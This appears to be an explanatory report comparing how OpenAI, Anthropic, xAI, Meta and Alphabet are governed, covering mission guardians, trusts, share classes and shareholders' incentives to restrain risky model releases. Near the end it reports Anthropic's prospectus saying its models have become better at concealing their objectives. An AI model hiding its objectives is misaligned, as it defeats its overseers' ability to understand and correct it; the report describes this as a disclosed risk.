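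The exchange also gave the foundation a reason to care about the share price. A foundation with 26 percent of the shares has $260 million less to give away for every $1 billion the company loses in value. Its directors cannot keep that money for themselves, but they may hesitate to delay a product if that would mean fewer grants for medical research.

### What the attorneys general required

Delaware and California allowed the restructuring after OpenAI accepted several conditions. The most unusual requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security.

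This is stricter than the PBC statute, which requires directors to balance the two. Suppose OpenAI could reduce a serious risk by delaying a model for three months, at a cost of $5 billion. The directors of another PBC could decide that $5 billion was too much. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider the cost to shareholders, but they could still argue that the company needs the money to pursue its mission, which leaves them considerable discretion.

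The foundation also has a safety and security committee that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even if the company's own rules would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and may observe the company's board meetings, but is not a director of the company.

When the restructuring took effect, everyone else on the foundation's board was also a director of the company. If these directors approved a reckless release, they would also make up most of the board that could replace them. Delaware required that, within a year, the foundation have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board, including the committee's chair, but two directors could only object, not outvote the rest.

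OpenAI must also notify Delaware's attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance. This helps with a weakness of the PBC statute, which lets only shareholders sue over the balance of interests. An attorney general can act for the public without owning shares. But both attorneys general are elected officials with many other duties, and neither office specializes in AI.

### Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's plans to sell shares

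Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded xAI, a competitor. He sued to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership and undo its conversion into a for-profit business, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). In May 2026, a federal jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case.

Laws set time limits on lawsuits partly because memories fade and documents disappear. The period often starts when the person suing learned of the problem or should have learned of it. This makes it hard for a donor who thinks a charity is abandoning its purpose to decide when to sue. OpenAI changed in stages, starting with a subsidiary it announced in 2019. A donor who sues at the first stage can show little harm, but may miss the deadline by waiting until the harm is obvious.

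The verdict therefore left open whether OpenAI had kept its promises to its early donors, but it removed an obstacle to selling shares to the public. In June, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed the first paperwork for a sale. It had not chosen a date, and it said that some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. O'Brien put OpenAI's value at $852 billion and quoted an analyst who thought the company had few other ways to raise the money it needs. According to later reports, OpenAI has postponed the sale until 2027.

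A listing would also make it much easier for shareholders to enforce OpenAI's duties as a PBC, because the stake they need to sue would fall from about $17 billion, at that valuation, to $2 million. Those who sued might be worried about safety, or might think the directors were giving too little weight to profit.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its charter commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", in the words of its October 2026 filing for a public share sale. The filing set out five classes of shares, which separate votes from profits more thoroughly than most companies' shares do.

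| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | 49.9 percent of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which has one share | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
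| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has one share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the other three are elected by general vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the trust's and the founders' powers together, because they apply to different votes. The founders can't choose most of the board, and the trust has no say in ordinary shareholder resolutions.

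If a shareholder proposed that Anthropic publish more of its safety tests, the founders could defeat the proposal by voting their Class F share against it. Even if every Class A share supported the proposal, it would fail by 50.1 percent to 49.9. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Public investors have the most influence when a majority of the founders cannot agree, because the Class F votes then follow the split among Class A shares. If Class A shares were divided 70 to 30 in favour, the proposal would pass by the same margin.

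Before the listing, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' special share, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. People who bought shares in November knew about it in advance. Friedman's objection to managers who change a company's aims after investors have paid is therefore weak here.

Issuing more shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1 percent. They lose it only if their jointly owned company has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Class A shareholders would then control the general vote.

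Even then, they could not take over quickly. Once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Even if a hostile buyer bought every Class A share, the trust would still elect four directors, and its right to do so does not expire.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the trust to give people with no financial interest in the company power over its board. It has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms. The trustees can reappoint one another indefinitely, and they also fill vacancies. They must give a committee of Anthropic's board advance notice of their choice, but Zinner does not mention any right for the committee to reject it.

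In 2023, Anthropic announced that the trust would be able to elect more directors as time passed and the company raised more money. By February 2026, the trust had the right to elect four of the company's seven directors. In April, it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic presented the appointment as a way to bring in experience from a highly regulated industry.

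When Narasimhan joined, directors chosen by the trust held a majority of the seats for the first time, but only briefly. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Jay Kreps, another of the trust's choices, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so for several months the trust's directors could have lost a vote they would have won with a fourth director. The trust could have restored the majority at any time by filling the seat.

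Zinner reports that one of the four seats requires additional approval, so the trust can fill only three of the seven seats on its own.

The trust also has little direct power over what Anthropic does. According to the filing, it has no authority over strategy or daily management, so trustees do not decide whether to release a model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. It would probably do this through its directors. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give the trust time to talk to its directors or replace them.

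That makes the trustees' judgment important. When Anthropic listed its shares, the four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a think tank on national security; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist at Harvard. The fifth seat was empty. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not one for AI safety. Its members may be good at choosing honest and competent directors, but they may find it harder to tell when those directors have accepted a poor technical argument that a model is safe.

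### Who can overrule the trust

Trustees who choose their own successors could make bad decisions for years, and nobody could vote them out. Berle had a similar worry about managers who answer to no one. Anthropic addresses this by letting other people override the trust, though who can do so has changed.

In 2023, Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power, because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections with experience. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, said in 2024 that Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares would not count towards the supermajority.

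Outsiders could not check the details, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. loops read the charter that Anthropic had adopted in September 2026 and found no way for shareholders to override the trust. The charter allowed the trust's special shares to become ordinary ones only if the trust consented and supermajorities of several share classes approved. loops presumed that the unpublished trust agreement contained such an override. The charter also referred to a secret voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust could appoint. On October 22, four days before the public filing, Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

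Anthropic changed its charter again for the listing. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree.

| Date | Who could overrule the trust |
|---|---|
| 2023 | A large supermajority of voting shareholders |
| September 2026 | Nobody under the charter alone, though the unpublished trust agreement may still have contained the failsafe |
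| From the November 2026 listing | The founders and employees together |

Since the change, investors who want faster profits can no longer assemble a supermajority against the trust unless the founders join them. But the change also left the trust weakest in a dispute with the founders, who run the company. If the trustees' directors wanted to dismiss Dario Amodei for releasing a dangerous model, the founders could ask employees to help them remove the trust's powers.

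Employees would then have the deciding vote. They know more about the models than most investors do, and some of them joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI. Their Class E shares carry no claim on profits, but many employees also own Class A shares. Someone with $5 million of Class A stock might lose $1 million if a long delay cut the share price by 20 percent. Employees also work for the founders, who can promote or dismiss them.

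Overruling the trust would not end Anthropic's status as a PBC. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the trust's share. Removing those provisions would take a further charter change, which Delaware law requires the board to propose and shareholders to approve. The founders can block such a change with their 50.1 percent, and so can the trust's directors as long as the trust controls the board.

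### Who receives Anthropic's profits

Anthropic does not cap investors' returns. Class A and Class N shares have equal claims on its profits, so if it paid out $1 billion, Amazon would receive about $146 million and Google about $134 million.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at November's offer price of $83. The fund can give money to charities or support Anthropic's mission in other ways. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, it has no power over the board, so it can't constrain how the company makes money.

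Anthropic's founders each had about 240 million Class A shares before the listing, together roughly 9 percent of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. At a typical company with special voting shares, a founder who did that would also lose most of their votes. At Anthropic, a founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and still help decide how to vote the Class F share.

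This brings the founders closer to the small shareholders in Hart and Zingales's theory, who are more willing to prevent harm because they bear so little of the cost. Suppose a safety measure reduced the company's value by $50 billion. The founders would lose about $4.5 billion between them today, but only $900 million after giving away 80 percent of their shares. They might still care about the full $4.5 billion if the shares had gone to charities they support.

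Jensen and Meckling would have worried about the same numbers, because a founder with a small stake and a secure majority of the votes also loses little by wasting other people's money. The trust is the main protection against this, since its four directors could outvote the founders on the board and replace the chief executive.

### xAI's short life as a benefit corporation

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to have a positive effect on society and the environment. xAI had given up that status by May 2024 without announcing it, and the change attracted little public attention until August 2025.

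xAI made this change after Musk had first sued OpenAI, in February 2024, accusing it of abandoning its mission for profit. The change does not disprove his accusation, but it shows how little benefit status may mean when a company has no separate body to defend it. xAI had no foundation or trust that could object, and because it had never been a charity, no attorney general had charitable assets to protect. Its shareholders could end the commitment themselves, and the people who were supposed to benefit had no vote.

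xAI merged with Musk's social network, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined business in February 2026. SpaceX is an ordinary company in which Musk has a majority of the votes. As the parent company, it can appoint and remove xAI's directors, and xAI's profits belong to it. O'Brien reported in June that SpaceX was presenting itself to investors as a space company focused on AI.

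The takeover also made it harder for investors to object to what xAI does. An investor who dislikes xAI's safety practices can sell their SpaceX shares, but that means giving up a stake in rockets and satellites too. If they keep the shares, they can't outvote Musk.

### Founder control without a mission

Founders also control Meta and Alphabet, which develop some of the most capable AI models but have no legal duty to balance profit against a public benefit. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg had about 61 percent of Meta's votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had slightly more than half of Alphabet's.

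Some founders, such as Mark Zuckerberg, hold special shares with ten votes each. If a founder owned 13 of a company's 100 shares, all of this kind, and the other 87 had one vote each, the founder would have 130 of the 217 votes, or about 60 percent. When founders sell such shares, the extra votes normally disappear. Unlike Anthropic's founders, Zuckerberg therefore has to keep a large part of his wealth in Meta to keep control of it, which gives him a strong interest in its share price.

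Investors have become used to founder control. In 2025, 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Lichtenberg cites research by Jay Ritter, a finance professor, who found that technology companies with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may have helped, or the founders of the most promising companies may have been able to demand it.

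DeepMind, the British AI company Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would limit Google's control over its technology. Google rejected the proposal and ended the talks in 2021.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Meta and Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects directors | The foundation | The trust elects four; the general vote, which the founders control, elects three | SpaceX, which Musk controls | Shareholders, with founders holding most of the votes |
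| Who can remove them | The foundation | The trust for its four; the general vote for the others | SpaceX | The same shareholders |
| Who receives profits | Shareholders, including the foundation | Holders of Class A and N shares, including a public benefit fund | SpaceX's shareholders | Shareholders |
| Duty to a mission | Must balance it with profit, but may consider only the mission on safety | Must balance it with profit | None since 2024 | None |
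| Who can change the rules | The board and shareholders, after notifying Delaware | The board and the founders; founders and employees can overrule the trust | Musk | The board and the founders |

The structures also differ in what happens when the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's trust to run the company once enough founders have left, and OpenAI's foundation doesn't depend on any founder's shares. If Zuckerberg, Page and Brin sold their shares, control of Meta and Alphabet would pass to the other investors.

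## Can a mission hold against investors?

OpenAI and Anthropic rely on mission guardians, people who can overrule investors to protect a company's stated mission and who normally have no financial stake in the company. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because the company keeps needing investors' money. Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that guardians may also do too much.

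Jesse Fried, a co-author of the study of net payouts, and Idan Reiter argue that guardians lack the incentives that ordinary directors and managers have. Investors can dismiss directors who waste their money, and a company can pay its managers more when profits rise. But nobody can measure benefits to humanity well enough to pay guardians for producing them, and guardians who choose their own successors answer to no one. Even sincere guardians can therefore make an expensive mistake without anyone stopping them. In the worst outcome, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", guardians harm investors and also set back the mission they meant to protect. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that combined such guardians with investors who had sharply different aims, and they think double trouble has already happened at two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI.

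### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and kept control after selling shares to the public. By 1999, the shares had fallen nearly 50 percent from their peak. Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought the company in 2000 and agreed to share power over it with an 11-member board. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. The board looked after the social mission and the brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought would damage the brand's integrity. Unilever chose two directors, and the other nine chose their own colleagues and successors, so Unilever could not replace them even though it was the only shareholder.

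The two sides kept their disputes private for two decades. The directors say that the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, and that Unilever kept it open after they objected.

The arrangement broke down in a dispute over Israel. Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's there under licence since the late 1980s, including in territories Israel has controlled since 1967. In July 2020, the directors, led by Anuradha Mittal, decided to end sales in Israeli settlements in those territories. Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location, so Zinger could not easily stop selling in the settlements and carry on elsewhere. Despite Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced in July 2021 that it would not renew his licence. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel under a different arrangement, but the directors publicly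 disowned that promise.

At least half a dozen American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger and others sued. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever soon lost almost $10 billion in market value. Gioino's *Harvard Law* (2026), an interview with Fried, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced in September 2022 that he would retire.

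The boycott probably caused only part of this. Unilever published disappointing results in the same week as the announcement, and its failed bid for the consumer health business of the drug company GSK upset investors in January 2022. The pension funds' holdings were worth almost $1 billion, less than 1 percent of Unilever's value. But if the boycott caused even a twentieth of a $20 billion fall, it cost shareholders $1 billion, about three times the $326 million Unilever had paid for Ben & Jerry's.

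The directors had tried to end Zinger's licence, but in June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued Unilever and won a settlement in which it promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups. A later amendment added $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers. The directors sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of withholding money and censoring statements about Gaza, which Unilever denied.

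Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum imposed a nine-year limit on directors' service, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct.

In August 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the second lawsuit and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The judge held that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors sue on the company's behalf over the appointment and removal of directors. The independent directors could still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue for the missed payments themselves. Cohen said the dispute was about whether the company "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with", as Wells-Spackman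 reported in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch* (2026).

Whether the guardians defeated their own mission depends on what it was. Fried and Reiter describe the historical mission as a mixture of sustainability, philanthropy and support for cooperatives, and note that the charter calls it "nonpartisan". But the charter also commits the company to eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities", so the directors had some basis for their view. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may have mainly wanted to take a public stand, in which case they succeeded. Fried has disclosed serving as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

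The directors could start an expensive fight but lacked the power to win it, because Unilever controlled the money, the staff and the chief executive, and could sell part of the business to get around them.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit board had far more formal power when it dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. Its members were Altman; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to press reports, some directors also feared he was selling products too hastily, and he had clashed with Toner over a paper that criticized OpenAI's approach to safety.

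Brockman resigned in protest. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, then replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. When an OpenAI executive objected that directors could not have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission.

| Group | Formal power over the decision | What it did |
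|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's board | Could appoint and dismiss the chief executive | Dismissed Altman, then took him back |
| Microsoft, with 49 percent of the business | No board seat | Offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues |
| Other investors | No power to replace the board | Campaigned for Altman's return |
| Employees | No power to replace the board | About 700 of 770 threatened to leave for Microsoft |

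Murati and Sutskever both signed the employees' letter, although Sutskever had helped remove Altman. On November 22, the board gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, every director except D'Angelo left, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

Fried and Reiter see two problems here: the board nearly wiped out the investors, and Altman kept his job while most of the directors lost theirs. Murati and Sutskever, who reportedly cared more about safety than many of their colleagues, later founded competing companies. Fried told Gioino that the guardians had achieved "the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it".

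Investors narrowly avoided harm. In February 2024, employees sold shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The harm to safety is harder to judge, because nobody knows what Altman would have done under the old board, or whether Murati and Sutskever would have stayed. Toner and McCauley drew a different lesson than Fried and Reiter did, arguing in The Economist in 2024 that AI companies should not govern themselves.

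The board also handled the dismissal badly. It gave Microsoft only a few minutes' notice and seems not to have expected most of the staff to side with Altman. A better-prepared board might have kept enough staff to survive, but it would still have depended on employees who could leave.

### Drift led by employees and suppliers

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats the same five days as evidence that guardians are too weak. Hart and Zingales had explained amoral drift mainly through takeovers of listed companies. OpenAI was private and faced no threat of a hostile bid, so the chapter attributes the pressure to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a large claim on future profits and also provide something essential to the company.

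An ordinary shareholder who disagrees with the board can sell. An engineer can take scarce skills to a competitor, and a supplier of computing power can stop a developer's work. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off its server access.

The employees had a lot of money at stake. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million when OpenAI was valued at $29 billion would have had about $2.8 million at $80 billion. During the crisis, outside investors were backing out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering writing down their own stakes to zero. Employees may also have admired Altman or thought the board had treated him unfairly, so their letter does not prove that they acted for money.

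The chapter discusses giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. But somebody would have to measure safety, and a dangerous mistake might be discovered long after the usual three-year performance period. Another idea is a bond that the company need not repay if it keeps to its mission. If a developer borrowed $1 billion this way, breaking its commitments would cost shareholders $1 billion. That might deter them from a shortcut worth $500 million, but not from one worth $5 billion. The chapter also expresses doubt that enough investors would buy such bonds.

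The two accounts agree that the board had legal authority but could not make employees and Microsoft accept its decision. Fried and Reiter conclude that investors need protection from guardians, and giving investors more power would provide some. But it would do nothing to protect guardians from superstakeholders, which the chapter concludes is necessary.

### Earning money for a charity

Charitable foundations control many successful companies, especially in northern Europe. Fried and Reiter distinguish companies that a charity controls to earn money from those it controls to pursue a social mission. Most of these successful companies are of the first kind, while OpenAI is of the second.

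The Hershey Company, an American chocolate maker, is in the second group. A trust with about 80 percent of the votes appoints Hershey's directors and uses its income from the company to support a school. If a lawful product would earn Hershey $100 million but do $300 million of harm to strangers, trustees whose duty is to fund the school would have a financial reason to want Hershey to sell it. Guardians with a duty to humanity should try to stop the sale.

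The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. It supports medical research and humanitarian causes, and it aims to give the company a stable base for its business. The foundation can also be a demanding owner. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to competitors in obesity drugs, the company's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave because they could not agree with the foundation about the board's future.

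Henry Hansmann, who had helped declare shareholder primacy the winner in 2001, later studied foundation-owned companies with the Danish economist Steen Thomsen. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), they found that such companies in Denmark performed better when the foundation's board was more distant from the company's managers. They suggest that distance helps foundation directors act as "virtual owners" who judge the managers from outside. Distance may not be the cause, since a successful company might attract a more independent foundation board.

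OpenAI's foundation has little of this distance, because nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on its board, which fits the Danish pattern better. One concern in the *Harvard Law Review* chapter is that trustees with one-year terms will not come to feel like owners. But the trustees can reappoint each other, and Neil Shah has served since 2023.

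Hansmann and Thomsen measured business performance, so their results cannot show that a foundation will give up profit for the public. They do counter the broader claim that a company must do badly if the people who control it choose their own successors and cannot keep its profits. OpenAI's foundation now has both a public purpose and a financial one, since it must protect humanity but also owns shares that pay for its grants.

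### The designers' case for Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's legal advisers John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman defended its trust in 2023 as a way to limit both investors and trustees. They said the failsafe, which let a large supermajority of shareholders change the trust, protected investors. One reason they gave for raising the required majority over time was "the increasing need for commitment as the company's technology grows more powerful".

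Fried and Reiter call the failsafe a "kill switch" and think it makes a disaster like Ben & Jerry's much less likely. The trustees are also allowed to weigh profit alongside the mission, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore profit on questions of safety. Fried expects trustees to push the company in their preferred direction but back off if investors strongly object. But he told Gioino that having to win over the trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

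Fried and Reiter do not expect investors to use the switch when humanity is really in danger. That is plausible if everyone agrees about the danger. But trustees might see a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in a model that most investors consider harmless. The investors would then think the trustees were being unreasonable, which is when the two expect them to use the switch. Investors could therefore remove wise trustees they did not believe, as well as foolish ones.

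The advisers said that shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough could also sue to enforce the trust. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter notes that such shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but would be very unlikely to sue lax trustees who allowed a dangerous but profitable product.

Fried and Reiter published their paper in May 2026, before Anthropic's listing left the founders and employees able to overrule the trust if they act together. Outside shareholders are therefore more exposed to bad trustees than the paper suggests, and depend on the founders to protect them. Each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, which gave the founders a strong reason to stop trustees from ruining the company. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the founders will probably also control the board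 committee whose consent the trust needs to appoint or remove its fourth director.

### Has the mission cost Anthropic money?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of an AI developer risking money for a principle. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. It later demanded to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon also moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to military contractors. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

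The contract was worth about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue between July and September 2026, but the label could have cost much more. The refusal also won admirers, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, so the dispute did not cripple the company, but nobody can say how much it would have earned without it.

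It is also doubtful that Anthropic's structure caused the refusal. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced and defended it, and there is no public sign that investors tried to reverse it or that the trust had to insist on it. An ordinary company with the same chief executive could have done the same, since courts would probably have treated the refusal as a business decision. Although the dispute is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will risk revenue for some principles, it does little to show that the trust could make them do so.

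Anthropic also loosened its commitment that month to pause work on a model that might be dangerous. The new policy allowed it to continue if a competitor had released a comparable or better model, which is when a pause hurts a developer most.

Mowshowitz's close reading of Anthropic's prospectus has a section headed "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits". But Mowshowitz also thought the company was playing down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to accept "real costs for safety", partly to sound more like a normal company. Telling investors that profit may not always come first makes it harder for them to complain later, but it does not commit Anthropic to giving up any particular amount.

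### How to tell whether a structure works

Around the time of the listing, several experts said that Anthropic's structure had not yet faced a serious test. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the test would come when the public benefit became costly. She also worried that people in Silicon Valley are so sure their work helps humanity that they may not ask how to measure the benefit.

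Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explained how benefit status could matter in a takeover. Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter in 2022 that, in Gadinis's view, its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price. But in *Berkeley Law professor* (2026), a Fortune article, Gadinis argued that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery", and he doubted how far the company's trust could enforce it. Trustees who disagree with the directors they chose have to make the effort to remove them, and they may not be able to remove a majority of the board.

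Sharma (2026) proposed in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that investors check whether the authority to pause a release still holds when the company misses a revenue target. For example, a developer might be $2 billion short of its quarterly target and have a new model ready that would make up the difference. Its safety staff want two more months of tests, but the founders want to release it now. If directors chosen by the guardians insist on the tests and the founders comply, the structure has changed the decision, at a known cost in revenue.

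Outsiders would learn less from other outcomes. If the founders chose to wait, the guardians may have been unnecessary. If the company released the model, the guardians may have failed, or may have had good reason to think it was safe. Strong guardians might also never have to vote against anything, because managers would drop proposals they expected the guardians to reject.

Outsiders would therefore need to know who proposed a release, who objected, what changed and what the company expected the change to cost. The Waterbury plant case comes closest to this, because the directors named a proposal that Unilever dropped after they objected. But they described it in a lawsuit 14 years later, and gave only their side. Gadinis expects public companies to reveal more because investors keep asking questions. Anthropic could also use the report it owes shareholders at least every two years to list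 the decisions that the trust's directors changed and what each change cost.

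## Who has a reason to restrain an AI developer?

Mission guardians are one possible check on an AI developer. Investors, customers, employees and governments could also slow a company down, but their reasons differ and each group sees only part of what the company does.

| Group | What it gains from restraint | What it can observe | How it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Protection for their shares | Accounts and published risk reports | Vote, sell or refuse new money |
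| Customers | A product that works and does them no harm | The product's behaviour in their own use | Switch to a rival |
| Employees | A safer world and a clear conscience | Models and decisions before release | Object, resign or speak publicly |
| Governments | Protection for the public | Whatever the law or the company lets them see | Legislate, sue, block a release or stop buying |

Suppliers of computing power have influence too, but they mostly gain when a developer buys more.

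### What shareholders stand to lose

Consider a developer worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it listed. Releasing a new model would make its shareholders $30 billion richer, but there is a 0.1 percent chance that the model would do $100 trillion of harm to other people and destroy the company.

The shareholders' expected loss is 0.1 percent of $1.5 trillion, or $1.5 billion, so on average the release leaves them $28.5 billion better off. Everyone else's expected loss is $100 billion. Society is therefore $71.5 billion worse off on average, but limited liability lets shareholders ignore almost all of the harm.

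Some of the harm would fall on shareholders too. If it were spread evenly over eight billion people, each would lose $12,500, or $12.50 in expectation. Someone with $100,000 of shares would gain about $1,900 on average from the release, so they would have no financial reason to object.

The answer may change if the catastrophe would kill the shareholders themselves. A person who would pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying should oppose the release unless they own more than about $526,000 of shares. A founder with $20 billion of shares would gain $380 million from it on average. Hart and Zingales argued that small shareholders are more willing than large ones to prevent harm to strangers. In this case, small shareholders have more reason to prevent the harm even if they care only about themselves.

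### Liability, insurance and wider ownership

Liability works well when a company can afford to pay for the harm, as with the paint factory's solvent. It adds no deterrent against the $100 trillion catastrophe, because the company is already worthless in that case and its shareholders have no more of their investment to lose. The table shows how other rules would change this calculation.

| Rule or situation | Shareholders' expected cost | Their average gain from the release |
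|---|---|---|
| The company pays damages until it is bankrupt | $1.5bn | +$28.5bn |
| Its shareholders also own a fifth of all other companies, which would lose $30tn | $7.5bn | +$22.5bn |
| Its shareholders must pay damages out of $20tn of other wealth | $21.5bn | +$8.5bn |
| The company must first insure the whole harm at a fair price | $101.5bn | −$71.5bn |

Broad ownership gives shareholders slightly more reason to restrain a developer, because diversified investors bear part of the damage to other companies. Making shareholders personally liable for the damage, as Hansmann and Kraakman proposed for accidents, gives them a stronger reason. But liability would stop this release only if the shareholders had over $28.5 trillion of other wealth that a court could still collect after a catastrophe.

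Compulsory insurance seems better than the other options because the company pays before anything goes wrong, but no insurer could honour the policy. An insurer with $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $0.5 billion, and it might sell the policy for far less than $100 billion. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Smaller policies would still be useful, because an insurer that had to pay the first $50 billion of claims would have a good reason to inspect the developer's safeguards.

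A government could instead charge the developer $100 billion for the expected harm, or forbid the release. Either way, somebody has to estimate the chance of disaster. A company that estimated it at one in a million would calculate an expected harm of only $100 million and conclude that the release was well worth it.

### What investors can see and do

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus for investors describe risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also says that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well they follow its intentions.

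These disclosures cover risks to Anthropic. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus leaves out the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions workers losing their skills. Chakravorti wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". In the example above, a prospectus would disclose the $1.5 billion to investors, and the Public Risk Statement would disclose the $100 billion to the public.

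Investors who wanted restraint would find it hard to enforce. The founders' special share outvotes all other shares combined on general matters. Sharma reports that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the terms of Anthropic's trust only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake until the case ends. At Anthropic's valuation, that stake is worth roughly $100 billion.

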